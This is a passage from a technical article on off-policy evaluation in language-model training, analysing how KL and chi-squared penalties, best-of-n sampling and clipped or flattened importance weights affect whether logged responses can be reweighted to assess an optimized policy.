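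Longer responses do not worsen the mismatch if the policies differ in only one choice. Suppose the logging policy refuses 10 percent of requests and the optimized policy refuses 40 percent, but both draw their refusals from the same distribution, and likewise their answers. A refusal then has a weight of 4 and an answer a weight of 0.67, however long they are. D'Amour and colleagues describe the general case, where overlap in a summary of the data is enough if the summary contains everything that distinguishes the two groups. Training that changes tone or wording throughout a response is unlikely to meet this condition.

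### Ordinary token ratios after an improbable prefix

The distribution of single-token ratios can show almost no difference between two policies even when a whole response has an extreme weight. Suppose the logging policy begins one answer in 10,000 with "Certainly", the optimized policy begins 80 percent of its answers that way, and both policies give the same probabilities to every later token. In a 500-token answer beginning with "Certainly", 499 of the ratios are exactly 1, but the answer's weight is 8,000.

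*How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?* (Tian, Xie and Wei, 2026) analyzes the opposite case, in which the log contains many responses that the current policy now almost never writes. GRPO is a common training method that weights each token by its own ratio. In the paper's example, a response has two tokens. Suppose the logging policy chooses a certain first token half the time and the current policy chooses it once in 20,000 times. After that token, both policies always write the same second one.

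The ratio for the second token is 1, so GRPO gives it full weight. But the ratio for the prefix, the text before it, is 0.0001, so the current policy almost never reaches that token's position. Tian and colleagues prove that the chi-squared divergence between the two policies' prefixes can be arbitrarily large while every later token ratio stays at 1. Their divergence runs from the logging policy to the current one, so it becomes large when the current policy has almost stopped producing prefixes that the logging policy produced. The divergence used above, which governs the effective sample size, runs in the opposite direction and becomes large when the current policy produces prefixes that are missing from the log.

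Researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model with 7 billion parameters, on samples reused for 1,024 updates. With the usual tight limits on token ratios, accuracy leveled off early. With loose limits, accuracy rose faster and then collapsed. Just before the collapse, the ratios of tokens in low-scoring responses had fallen sharply.

The researchers then removed different tokens from the updates to find the cause. When they dropped tokens with ratios below 0.0001 from low-scoring responses, training still collapsed. When they kept those tokens and dropped the later ones in the same responses, whose ratios were above that cutoff, training remained stable. The harmful updates came from tokens with ordinary ratios that followed a prefix the current policy would now almost never produce.

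Their final method drops any low-scoring response that contains such an extreme ratio. With samples reused for 1,024 updates, it averaged 48.0 percent accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks, compared with 41.8 percent for ordinary GRPO with the same reuse and 47.3 percent for GRPO with nearly fresh samples. An 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model did worse with the new method (48.2 percent) than with nearly fresh samples (50.3 percent). The test that located the harmful tokens used only the first model. On that model, dropping just the later tokens removed about 3 percent of all tokens from training.

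## Whether a KL penalty keeps reweighting feasible

Training against a reward model often includes a KL penalty. The objective is then the mean proxy reward minus β times the KL divergence from the reference policy, so an additional nat of divergence improves the objective only if it raises the mean reward by more than β. If the penalty kept importance weights small, a log from the reference policy could still be reweighted after training.

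### The exact optimum

Any positive KL penalty preserves overlap between the optimized policy and the reference policy, because without overlap the KL divergence is infinite and no finite reward can offset it.

The penalty also limits the weights. For a fixed prompt, write π₀(y) for the reference policy's probability of response y. Training tries to maximize:

penalized reward = Σ π(y) · [r(y) − β · log(π(y) / π₀(y))]

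To find the maximum, multiply each reference probability by exp(r/β) and divide by the total, Z:

π*(y) = π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z, where Z = Σ π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β)

Rearranging gives r(y) = β · log(π*(y) / π₀(y)) + β · log Z. Substituting this into the first formula leaves:

penalized reward = β · log Z − β · (KL divergence of π from π*)

The first term does not depend on π, and the second is zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the optimum. If the logged responses were sampled from the reference policy, the importance weight of a response y is exp(r(y)/β) / Z. When rewards lie between 0 and R, Z is at least 1, so no weight exceeds exp(R/β). Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) give the same upper bound, up to a constant factor, in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*. In the first four-response example, β = 1 gives optimized probabilities of 0.09, 0.17, 0.31 and 0.43, close to those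 in the table, and the largest weight is 4.3.

For a given prompt, these weights depend only on a response's proxy reward. The exact optimum therefore keeps the reference policy's relative probabilities among responses with the same score, so the average true outcome at that score does not change. A calibration curve fitted for that prompt would still apply to the optimized policy, provided the log contains scores as high as that policy's. But a trained network only approximates the optimum. It can raise the probability of some responses more than others with the same score, and then neither the ceiling nor the calibration argument is guaranteed to hold.

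A laboratory needs more data when the ceiling on the weights is higher. The bound that Ackermann and colleagues prove for their reweighted reward model is proportional to the largest weight of any comparison, and its sampling term is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of comparisons. A ceiling ten times higher therefore requires a hundred times as many comparisons to keep that term fixed.

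### How the weights grow as β falls

If rewards span 4 points, the ceiling exp(R/β) is about 3,000 at β = 0.5, 490 million at β = 0.2 and 5 × 10³⁴ at β = 0.05. These are worst cases, but the weights also grow quickly in a more typical one. Suppose that proxy rewards under the reference policy follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Then:

1. Multiplying that distribution by exp(r/β) and rescaling gives another normal distribution with the same standard deviation and a mean of 1/β.
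2. Z equals exp(1/(2β²)), so the log weight is r/β − 1/(2β²).
3. The KL divergence is the average log weight under the optimized policy, which is 1/β² − 1/(2β²) = 1/(2β²).
4. The log weight is normal, so the log-normal formulas from the previous section are exact here, and the effective fraction of the log is exp(−1/β²).

| β | Rise in mean proxy reward (standard deviations) | KL divergence (nats per response) | exp(KL) | Effective fraction of the log |
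|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.6 | 0.37 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 7 | 0.018 |
| 0.2 | 5 | 12.5 | 270,000 | 1 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| 0.05 | 20 | 200 | 7 × 10⁸⁶ | 2 × 10⁻¹⁷⁴ |

Training would probably stop well short of the score in the last row, and real rewards are unlikely to stay normal out to 20 standard deviations. But 0.05 is an ordinary setting, which Huang and colleagues treat as standard for DPO (direct preference optimization), a method that trains a policy directly on human comparisons without a separate reward model.

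The scale of the reward matters as much as β. If the reward has standard deviation σ, the divergence is σ²/(2β²), so doubling every reward quadruples the divergence. A looser limit applies even to imperfectly trained policies. If a policy has a higher penalized reward than the reference policy, its KL divergence is less than its gain in proxy reward divided by β. For a gain of 2 points at β = 0.05, that limit is 40 nats.

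### A low average can hide extreme weights

Even a small KL divergence does not guarantee a usable log, because it is an average. Suppose the optimized policy writes a certain kind of response 5 percent of the time, while the reference policy's total probability of writing that kind is exp(−100), or about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴. Otherwise the two policies write the same responses in the same proportions. The KL divergence is:

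0.05 · log(0.05 / exp(−100)) + 0.95 · log(0.95) ≈ 4.85 − 0.05 = 4.8 nats

A log of a million responses would almost certainly contain none of the rare kind, even though the exp(KL) rule suggests a minimum of only about 120. Every weight in the log would then be 0.95. If only the rare responses exploit a flaw in the reward model, the reweighted log gives an exploitation rate of zero when the true rate under the optimized policy is 5 percent.

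The log weights are too spread out for the rule to hold, as in the million-response example, because 5 percent of the optimized policy's responses have a log weight of 97. In the error bound of Chatterjee and Diaconis, the tail term alone is 2√0.05 ≈ 0.45 times the root-mean-square outcome until the log has about 10⁸² entries. A bound that large is of little use for ratings between 0 and 1.

The exact optimum of a KL-penalized objective can put substantial probability on responses that the reference policy almost never produces. Suppose β is 0.05, the reference policy produces a rare kind of response with probability of about e^-100, and the reward model scores that kind 4.85 and ordinary responses 0. The optimal policy then produces the rare kind about 5 percent of the time. With a score of 4.7 it would do so 0.25 percent of the time, and with a score of 5, half the time. A small error in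 the reward model can therefore determine whether such responses are negligible or common.

The problem also arises when the responses are less improbable. By the same calculation, if one in a million of the reference policy's responses is of a certain kind, a KL divergence of 2 nats is enough for that kind to make up 18 percent of the optimized policy's responses, and 5 nats is enough for 41 percent. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) similarly notes that a tiny, well-targeted change could substantially alter a policy's behavior within a small KL budget.

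A developer who samples 100 responses from the optimized policy and computes the log weight of each would see about five values of 97, but would miss them by recording only the average of all 100.

### The penalty measures distance from the reference policy, not the log

The KL penalty uses the reference model's full probabilities. If the logged text was generated with top-p sampling, the penalty measures divergence from a different policy than the one that generated the text. For example, a policy that training leaves unchanged has zero KL divergence from the reference policy, but its divergence from the top-p version of the reference is infinite because it sometimes chooses tokens that top-p excludes.

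At the kept mass of 0.99 per token used earlier, the log covers less than 1 percent of this policy's 500-token responses. Raising β cannot help, because it only pulls the optimized policy closer to this policy.

Reweighting toward the full policy depends on the divergence of the reference policy from its top-p version, which is infinite. The divergence in the other direction, of the top-p version from the reference policy, is finite, at log(1/0.95), or 0.05 nats, in the six-word example. An analyst who computed only this second divergence would conclude that truncation had changed almost nothing.

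Temperature creates a finite version of the same problem. If the reference model generated the log at a temperature of 0.5, its untempered distribution over the six words is 0.23 nats away from the log's distribution. A hundred such positions would add up to 23 nats even before any training. Most positions in real text are more predictable than this one, so the average would be lower.

A developer may also periodically replace the reference model with the latest checkpoint, which resets the penalty to zero. With normally distributed rewards and β = 0.5, each round ends 2 nats from its own starting point. After five rounds, the mean proxy reward has risen by 10 standard deviations. The policy is then 50 nats from the original model, not the 10 nats obtained by adding the rounds, because the divergence grows with the square of the total shift. Samples logged from the original model are by then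 useless for reweighting, even though the divergence from the current reference never exceeded 2 nats.

### KL divergences in published training runs

*WebGPT* (2021), a paper on language models that search the web before answering questions, reports the KL divergence at which its reinforcement learning runs stopped. The figures are totals for a whole episode, including browsing, and are measured from a model trained to imitate human demonstrations. The last two columns give the results of applying the exp(KL) rule and the log-normal formula to those totals.

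| Model size (parameters) | KL divergence (nats per episode) | exp(KL) | Effective fraction if weights are log-normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 760 million | 10.5 | 36,000 | 8 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 13 billion | 6.8 | 900 | 1 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 175 billion | about 12 | 160,000 | 4 × 10⁻¹¹ |

The penalty coefficient was 0.02, so a KL divergence of 12 nats reduced the reward by only 0.24 points. The researchers relied partly on early stopping. They chose when to stop based on the reward-model score within a KL budget, and for the largest model they used human evaluations to compare a couple of budgets.

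Some software reports KL per token, and those figures need multiplying by the response length before any comparison with these totals.

Gao and colleagues ran most of their reinforcement learning without a penalty and found that the KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps. At that rate, a run that is 3 nats from its starting point halfway through is 12 nats away at the end, and exp(KL) rises from 20 to 160,000. In separate runs with a penalty, they scored the policy with a large reward model that stood in for human judges. This score depended only on the KL divergence the policy had reached, so the penalty's effect resembled stopping earlier. At a given divergence, the penalty allowed a higher proxy reward but did not measurably improve the large model's score. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may be sensitive to the training settings.

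More recent papers differ in whether they use the penalty. Ackermann and colleagues, who train on human preferences, subtract it to keep the model close to the text the reward model learned from. Wang and colleagues use no KL term in their mathematics experiments. A penalty is less needed when answers can be checked, but a log from the starting model can become less useful for reweighting just as quickly. Whether a log is still usable therefore depends on how far the policy diverged during the run, with or without a penalty in the objective.

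### Best-of-n keeps every weight below n

Best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses from the reference policy and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward, directly limits each weight to at most n. A response can be kept only if at least one of the n draws produced it, and the probability of that is at most n times the response's probability under the reference policy.

If no two responses tie, there is an exact formula. Let q be the share of the reference policy's responses to the same prompt that score lower than y. Any of the n draws can be y, and the other n − 1 must score lower, so:

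w(y) = n · qⁿ⁻¹

When each response is individually improbable, q is uniform between 0 and 1 under the reference policy. The mean squared weight is then n²/(2n − 1), so the effective sample size is a fraction (2n − 1)/n² of the log, or about 2/n for large n.

The usual formula for the KL divergence of best-of-n is log n − (n − 1)/n. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) proves that this is an upper bound and not always the exact value. In one example with four possible responses, best-of-2 gives weights of 0.4, 1.1, 1.6 and 1.9 and a KL divergence of 0.16 nats, while the formula gives 0.19.

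| n | KL divergence by the formula (nats) | Effective fraction for best-of-n | Effective fraction for log-normal weights at the same KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.6 | 0.44 | 0.28 |
| 16 | 1.8 | 0.12 | 0.025 |
| 64 | 3.2 | 0.031 | 0.0017 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 0.002 | 0.000007 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 0.00003 | 0.000000002 |

At n = 1,000, a log of 100,000 responses is equivalent to about 200 direct samples under best-of-n, but to less than one under log-normal weights with the same KL divergence. The last row uses the largest n that Gao and colleagues tested. They also found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL than best-of-n, both to improve the outcome and to overoptimize, and they advise against using KL to compare how much different methods optimize.

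Best-of-n also avoids the problem with truncated logs if it samples its candidates with the decoding settings used to produce the log, because the logging policy could then have generated every candidate. Overlap fails only if the candidates come from a less restricted sampler.

### Estimating best-of-n from one set of responses

The obvious way to evaluate best-of-64 is to draw 64 responses, keep the winner, measure its outcome and start again. This discards 63 responses each time and requires new draws for every other value of n. *WebGPT* describes an estimator that uses every response and works for all n at once:

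1. For each question, sample N answers, where N is at least the largest n of interest.
2. Sort them from lowest to highest by the reward model used for selection.
3. Count the groups of n answers in which the i-th answer has the highest score. Its n − 1 companions must all rank below it, so there are C(i − 1, n − 1) such groups, where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a.
4. Divide by C(N, n), the total number of groups, to get the answer's weight.
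5. Multiply each answer's outcome by its weight and add up the results.

With one each of A, B, C and D and n = 2, there are six possible pairs. A never wins, B wins one, C wins two and D wins three. The estimated mean outcome is (1 × 0.5 + 2 × 0.7 + 3 × 0.3) / 6 = 0.47, close to the 0.48 that best-of-2 would average under the first example's logging probabilities.

These are importance weights for a finite sample. When multiplied by N, they average exactly 1, and the top-ranked answer's weight is n. The estimator is therefore self-normalized and unbiased, whereas ordinary self-normalization introduces a bias. It also needs no token probabilities, so the errors in recorded log-probabilities described earlier do not affect it.

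To score the outcome, *WebGPT* used a second reward model trained on separate data, because selection had already favored answers that the first model overrated. The estimates predicted human preferences well up to n = 64. According to the paper, they should be too high for large enough n, when selection also starts to favor answers that the second model overrates. This weakness is in the outcome measure, and human ratings could replace the second model without any change to the weights.

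The main practical limitation is that the method needs at least n labeled responses to the same prompt. If a log has only one human rating per prompt, the laboratory can use the formula w = n · qⁿ⁻¹ instead. To estimate q, it samples extra responses from the logging policy and scores them with the reward model, which requires no further human ratings.

### Penalizing the weight instead of its logarithm

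Reinforcement learning can also limit its weights by using a chi-squared penalty. The KL penalty subtracts β times the log weight from each response's reward, whereas the chi-squared penalty subtracts a multiple of the weight itself. The average weight over the optimized policy's responses equals one plus the chi-squared divergence. In the example with a 5 percent share of very rare responses, the average log weight is 4.8 but the average weight is about 7 × 10⁴⁰, so no realistic reward could offset the chi-squared penalty on that policy.

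Huang and colleagues combine the two penalties. They keep a KL term because a pure chi-squared penalty can push some probabilities to zero, which would prevent them from rewriting the objective as a simple change to DPO. At the optimum of the combined penalty, each weight satisfies:

w(y) + log w(y) = (r(y) − c) / β

Here c is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. When the weight is large, the logarithm is small by comparison, so the weight grows in proportion to the reward instead of exponentially. No weight can exceed 1 + R/β. The weights average 1 under the reference policy, so at least one response has a weight of 1 or less, and the left side for that response is at most 1. Another response's reward can be higher by at most R, so its left side is at most 1 + R/β. If its weight is above 1, the logarithm is positive, so the weight must be below 1 + R/β.

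When rewards span 4 points, the ceiling on the importance weights is 9 at β = 0.5, 21 at β = 0.2 and 81 at β = 0.05. Under the KL penalty, the corresponding ceilings are about 3,000, 490 million and 5 × 10³⁴. The effective fraction of the log is at least one divided by the ceiling, so with the ceiling of 81 at β = 0.05, a log of 10,000 responses gives as much information as at least about 120 direct samples.

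Comparing the penalties at the same β exaggerates the combined penalty's advantage, because it also allows less optimization. In the first four-response example with β = 1, it reduces the largest weight from 4.3 to 2.1, but also reduces the mean proxy reward from 3.1 to 2.5. A fairer comparison uses normally distributed rewards and policies with the same rise in mean proxy reward.

| Rise in mean proxy reward | KL optimum | Pure chi-squared optimum | Best-of-n |
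|---|---|---|---|
| 2 standard deviations | 0.018 | 0.074 | 0.073 (n = 27) |
| 5 standard deviations | 1 × 10⁻¹¹ | 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 1 × 10⁻⁶ (n ≈ 2 million) |

The entries are effective fractions of the log. For a given rise in proxy reward, the KL optimum has the smallest possible KL divergence, yet its weights are much more unequal than those of the alternatives. Best-of-n does almost as well as the chi-squared optimum, which has the highest possible effective fraction. But even the chi-squared optimum has a very small effective fraction after a rise of 5 standard deviations, because such high scores are rare under the reference policy.

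### What chi-squared bounds prove about true outcomes

A bound on the chi-squared divergence also limits how wrong a proxy can become, without any reweighting. Let e(y) be the proxy's prediction error on a response. The average absolute error under the optimized policy equals the average of w(y) · |e(y)| under the logging policy, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives:

average absolute error under π ≤ √(1 + chi-squared divergence) × root-mean-square error on the log

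In the first example, the fitted line has a root-mean-square error of 0.154 on the log. Multiplying this by √2.21 gives an upper limit of 0.23 on the average absolute error under the optimized policy. The actual value is 0.22.

Huang and colleagues use an inequality of this kind to prove a guarantee for their training method. For any other policy, there is a β with which the trained policy's mean true reward falls short of that policy's by at most an amount proportional to √(K/n), where K is one plus that policy's chi-squared divergence from the reference policy and n is the number of human comparisons. The method can therefore do nearly as well as any policy that the data cover well, while the corresponding guarantees for DPO depend on how well the data cover the worst-covered policy that training could produce.

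The guarantee assumes that people choose between responses according to a standard model and that the policy class contains the optimum. Its constant grows exponentially with the range of the rewards, and the best β depends on quantities that the developer doesn't know.

Huang and colleagues' main illustration has four responses. The reference policy writes a safe response half the time, each of two rare responses once in 20,000 times, and a poor response otherwise. The safe response has a true reward of 0.5, one rare response has a reward of 1, and the other two responses have rewards of 0. With n = 10,000, there is about a 14 percent chance that neither rare response appears in the data, in which case a reward model may give the high score to the wrong one. If it does, the KL optimum at β = 0.05 writes the wrong response 69 percent of the time, while the combined penalty keeps this to about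 0.1 percent. Raising β to 0.1 would reduce the KL optimum's rate to 1.5 percent, so Huang and colleagues need a more elaborate construction to rule out every setting of β.

They also tested the method on summarizing online posts with a 1-billion-parameter model. They used GPT-4o to judge how often the model's summaries beat a baseline.

| β | Passes through the data | Win rate, combined penalty | Win rate, DPO |
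|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

At the standard setting (first row), the difference is within the noise. The combined penalty helps mainly when a developer trains for too long or sets β too low. These results are averages over three runs of a small model, and they measure summary quality, not how well one could evaluate the trained policy from a log.

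Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, prove a lower bound on the true outcome itself. Let ρ be the correlation between proxy and outcome on the reference policy's responses, and measure changes in each in standard deviations on those responses. Then:

rise in outcome ≥ (1/ρ) · [rise in proxy − √((1 − ρ²) · chi-squared divergence)]

The subtracted term is the largest rise in the proxy that could have come from the part of it uncorrelated with the outcome. In the first example, ρ is 0.62, the proxy rises by 1 standard deviation and the chi-squared divergence is 1.21. The formula then guarantees that the outcome rises by at least 0.22 standard deviations, or 0.042 on the original scale. The outcome actually rises by 0.05, from 0.40 to 0.45, so the bound is close.

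For larger changes, whether improvement is guaranteed depends on the policy. With normally distributed rewards and a correlation of 0.9, the KL optimum that raises the proxy by 2 standard deviations has a chi-squared divergence of 54. The bound is then negative, so it does not guarantee improvement. Best-of-27 raises the proxy by the same amount with a divergence of 13, and the bound guarantees that the outcome improves by at least 0.49 standard deviations.

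Laidlaw and colleagues assume overlap, so their bound gives no guarantee for responses the logging policy could not produce. The divergence must also be measured from the policy whose responses were used to measure the correlation. If those responses came from a top-p sampler, a chi-squared penalty toward the full reference model leaves the divergence from the sampler infinite, just as a KL penalty does.

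They compared the KL and chi-squared penalties in training a chatbot, with a small reward model as the proxy and a larger one as the true outcome. Without a penalty, the median true reward over five runs fell from 16.37 for the starting policy to 9.16. With the best coefficient for each penalty, it rose to 16.81 for KL and 16.94 for chi-squared. The difference between those two medians is smaller than the standard deviation across the KL runs, which was 0.27, compared with 0.07 for chi-squared. The chi-squared penalty also worked over a wider range of coefficients, which is useful when a developer cannot observe the true outcome to tune the coefficient against it.

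## What clipped and flattened weights estimate

Exact importance weights become unusable after a few nats of divergence, so practitioners usually shrink the largest ones before averaging. This lowers the variance of the estimate but adds bias. The table lists four common methods. In it, w is the exact weight of a response, and the last column gives settings for the first four-response example, where the log covers D.

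| Method | Weight used instead of w | Setting in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Cap | min(w, c) | c = 2 |
| Power (flattening) | w^η, with η between 0 and 1 | η = 0.5 |
| Mixture (relative weights) | w / (α + (1 − α)w) | α = 0.5 |
| Discard | w if w ≤ b, otherwise 0 | b = 2 |

The mixture weight divides the optimized policy's probability π by αμ + (1 − α)π instead of by the reference policy's probability μ, so it never exceeds 1/(1 − α).

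### The bias of each method

Write g(w) for the shrunken weight. The plain average then converges to:

Σ μ(y) · g(w(y)) · u(y) = Σ π(y) · [g(w(y)) / w(y)] · u(y)

and its bias is:

−Σ π(y) · [1 − g(w(y)) / w(y)] · u(y)

The ratio g(w)/w is the fraction of its proper contribution that a response keeps.

| Exact weight | Cap | Power | Mixture | Discard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1 | 2 | 1.6 | 1 |
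| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 10,000 | 0.0002 | 0.01 | 0.0002 | 0 |

Every method shrinks the weights most for the responses whose probability optimization has raised most. The power and mixture methods also inflate the weights of responses that optimization has made rarer. In the example, the cap affects only D, whose weight falls from 4 to 2. The bias is −0.4 × 0.5 × 0.3 = −0.06, so the estimated mean outcome is 0.39 instead of 0.45. A larger log does not reduce this bias unless the analyst raises the cap as the log grows.

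In return, the weights are more even. With the cap, 100 logged entries have an effective sample size of 63, compared with 45 for exact weights.

### A policy between the log and the target

When divided by the sum of the weights, the estimate converges to the mean for a different policy whose probabilities are proportional to μ(y) · g(w(y)). The gap in the table is the fitted line's average prediction minus the average true outcome.

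| Weights | Share of D | Mean proxy reward | Mean true outcome | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0.40 | 3.0 | 0.45 | 0.07 |
| Cap | 0.25 | 2.75 | 0.49 | 0.003 |
| Power | 0.22 | 2.5 | 0.44 | 0.02 |
| Mixture | 0.20 | 2.5 | 0.46 | 0.00 |
| Discard | 0 | 2.33 | 0.55 | −0.11 |
| None (logging policy) | 0.10 | 2.0 | 0.40 | 0.00 |

Capping, flattening and mixing preserve the order of the weights but shrink larger weights by a larger factor. For any quantity that rises with w, the estimate therefore lies between the logging policy's mean and the optimized policy's mean. The proxy reward usually rises with w, because optimization raises the probability of high-scoring responses. The true outcome does not have to rise with w, and here two of the three estimates of it lie above both policies' means.

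Discarding gives no such guarantee, because it removes D, whereas the logging policy produces D a tenth of the time. With a limit of 1 instead of 2, only A and B would remain, and the estimated proxy reward would be 1.67, below the logging policy's 2.0.

These methods distort the gap between the two means more than they distort either mean. Nearly all of the gap comes from D, so a laboratory using any of them would estimate the proxy's error as much smaller than it is, as zero, or even with the wrong sign. When reweighting is meant to check whether optimization has exploited the reward model, shrinking the largest weights removes the evidence of exploitation.

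If a policy is the exact optimum of a KL-penalized objective, its weights are proportional to exp(r/β). Raising them to the power η makes them proportional to exp(ηr/β), as they would be with a penalty of β/η. With β = 0.05 and η = 0.5, the reweighted log estimates results for the policy that is optimal at β = 0.1.

If the weights are log-normal and the KL divergence is L nats, raising the weights to the power η leaves an effective fraction exp(−2η²L) of the logged samples. It also moves the average log weight a fraction η of the way from its value under the logging policy to its value under the optimized policy. At 10 nats, a power of one third keeps 11 percent of the samples effective, compared with two billionths for exact weights, but the estimate then describes a policy only a third of the way to the optimized one.

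Shrinking the weights also makes their average unreliable as a check on overlap. In the example, the capped weights average 0.8 although overlap is complete. In the version where the logging policy never writes D, the exact weights average 0.6, but raising them to the power 0.001 brings the average to 0.999, even though none of the methods can recover a response that the log could not contain. An analyst should therefore compute the average before shrinking the weights.

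### Refitting the reward model on old comparisons

Ackermann and colleagues use shrunken weights to retrain a reward model without new human labels. They argue that as comparisons from the first policy accumulate, a fitted reward model approaches the best possible fit on that policy's responses. If the model class cannot represent human judgments exactly, the best fit on a later policy's responses generally differs. Even unlimited old data therefore leads to the wrong reward model for the later policy (statisticians call this inconsistency), and the policy updates computed from that model are generally inconsistent too.

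In the four-response example, the best straight line on the log is 0.16 + 0.12r. On the optimized policy's responses it is 0.51 − 0.02r, so a higher proxy reward no longer predicts a better outcome. Refitting with exact weights would recover the second line from a large enough log. A more flexible curve would need no reweighting in this example, so the argument depends on the reward model being too simple for what it has to represent.

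The weight for a comparison follows from the probability that it enters the log. That probability is the product of four terms: the prompt's probability, the policy's probability of each of the two responses, and the probability that a person prefers the winner. A change of policy affects only the two response terms, so the rest cancel:

pair weight = [π(winner) / π₁(winner)] · [π(loser) / π₁(loser)]

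Here π₁ is the first policy and π is the current one. Because the log weights of the two responses add, a pair's KL divergence is twice that of a single response. The experiments used 278,496 comparisons. Under the exp(KL) rule, that is the minimum needed for a divergence of 12.5 nats per pair, or only 6.3 nats per response.

The error bound has the same weakness. With probability at least 1 − δ, the refitted model's loss on the new policy exceeds the best possible loss by at most:

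4W · R + W · C · √((2/N) · log(2/δ))

W is the largest pair weight, C is the largest possible loss on one comparison, and N is the number of comparisons. R measures how easily the model class can fit random noise, and it shrinks as N grows. With 278,496 comparisons and δ = 0.05, the second term alone exceeds C once W passes 194, so the bound no longer guarantees anything. Two responses with a weight of 14 each are enough to pass that threshold, because their pair weight is 14 × 14 = 196.

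In principle, the reward model needs refitting after every policy update. Ackermann and colleagues make this affordable by working in stages:

1. Sample pairs of responses from the first policy, label them and fit a reward model.
2. Train the policy against that model on 100,000 generated samples, with a KL penalty toward the policy at the start of the stage.
3. Reset the value network, which predicts rewards during training, and the optimizer's state.
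4. Compute each old pair's weight under the current policy, and refit the reward model to the same labels with these weights.
5. Return to step 2, penalizing divergence from the current policy instead of the first one.

On eight A100 processors, three stages took 653 minutes, compared with 549 for ordinary training. Most of the time went into generating text.

### The win rates

A reward model with 8 billion parameters, instead of people, labeled the comparisons and judged how often the trained model's response beat a reference response. The baseline was PPO (proximal policy optimization), a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, except for the largest model, where it was GRPO (group relative policy optimization).

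| Task and model | DPO | PPO or GRPO | Two stages | Three stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 43.7% | 62.9% | 71.4% | 73.6% |
| Summaries, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 76.1% | 80.5% | 87.7% | 89.6% |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 64.8% | 47.3% | 63.4% | 75.4% |
| Summaries, Pythia 6.9B | 70.3% | 64.9% | 78.6% | 79.8% |
| Chatbot, Pythia 1B | 12.4% | 21.3% | 25.3% | 24.5% |
| Chatbot, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 67.6% | 66.1% | 68.5% | 69.5% |

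The first row averages three random seeds, with standard deviations of 2.7 points for PPO, 2.9 for two stages and 1.7 for three. The other rows are single runs. With GPT-4.1 nano as both labeler and judge, PPO won 57.0 percent of summarization comparisons, two stages won 62.9 percent and three stages won 70.4 percent. The staged procedure clearly improves on the baseline in summarization, and less clearly in the chatbot task.

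### Weights that are almost equal to one

All the language-model experiments in that table used a power of 0.001 and a mixture with α = 0.9. According to the paper's appendix, the mixture comes first and the power second:

weight = (w / (0.9 + 0.1w))^0.001

The part in brackets cannot exceed 10, so the weight cannot exceed 10^0.001, or 1.0023. The weight has no corresponding lower limit, but it falls very slowly.

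| Exact pair weight | Weight used in training |
|---|---|
| 10⁻²⁰ | 0.955 |
| 10⁻⁹ | 0.980 |
| 0.001 | 0.993 |
| 1 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 1.0023 |
| 10⁹ | 1.0023 |

The exact weights in the table span 29 orders of magnitude, but the largest weight used in training is only 5 percent larger than the smallest. Under the earlier interpretation, raising the weights to the power 0.001 amounts to replacing a policy trained with β = 0.05 with one trained with β = 50, which would be almost indistinguishable from the reference policy. Applying the formula to the four-response example changes the line's slope from 0.1200 to 0.1199, whereas exact weights would change it to −0.02. Weighting some comparisons a few percent less than others would probably change a reward model less than using a new random seed would.

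The error bound does not cover these weights either. Its proof requires the weighted loss to equal the loss on the new policy, which is true only for exact weights. Shrinking the weights reduces W to 1.0023, but the refitted model then approaches the best fit for a policy very close to the first one.

Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that flattening reintroduces some bias, but argue that it is worthwhile when data is limited. Responses in their chatbot experiments have 106 tokens, and they describe a power of 0.001 without the mixture as approximately the geometric mean of the token ratios, which they suggest as a guideline for choosing the power.

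A geometric mean is a sensible choice because it keeps long responses from receiving extreme weights just for being long. But for 106 tokens, it raises the weight to the power 1/106, or 0.0094, which is about nine times the power they used. For the 212 tokens of a pair, the power would be 0.0047, still almost five times the one they used.

They also tried several powers, each in a single two-stage run, on a variant of Pythia 1B trained on deduplicated text. PPO won 64.4 percent of comparisons on the same model.

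| Power | α | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.9 | 74.4% |
| 0.001 | 1 (no mixture) | 74.3% |
| 0.003 | 1 | 70.0% |
| 0.01 | 1 | 74.3% |
| 0.03 | 1 | 72.2% |

A power of 0.01, close to the geometric mean, does as well as 0.001, but the setting between them does worse. A thirtyfold change in the power has no consistent effect on the win rate, which is hard to explain if the weights cause the gain over PPO. The comparison omits a power of 0, which would retrain the reward model without weighting.

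### Which change produced the gain

The staged method also changes the KL reference and resets part of the training state. Ackermann and colleagues tested these two changes separately on Pythia 1B, with one random seed.

| Method | Win rate |
|---|---|
| PPO | 59.6% |
| PPO with resets only | 60.0% |
| PPO with only the KL reference changed | 67.5% |
| Full method, two stages | 68.6% |
| Full method, three stages | 71.7% |

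Changing the KL reference while keeping the original reward model accounts for 7.9 of the 12.1 points between PPO and the full method. The remaining 4.2 points could come from the weights, from retraining the reward model regardless of the weights, or from combining the changes. A second reward model fitted to the same comparisons makes somewhat different mistakes, so a policy that has exploited the first model's errors may lose that advantage even if every weight is 1.

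The variation across seeds in the main experiment suggests that the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of 3 to 4 points. Runs that share a starting model and a dataset may vary less, but a 4.2-point difference from one seed is weak evidence, and the 1.1-point difference separating two stages from the changed reference is weaker still.

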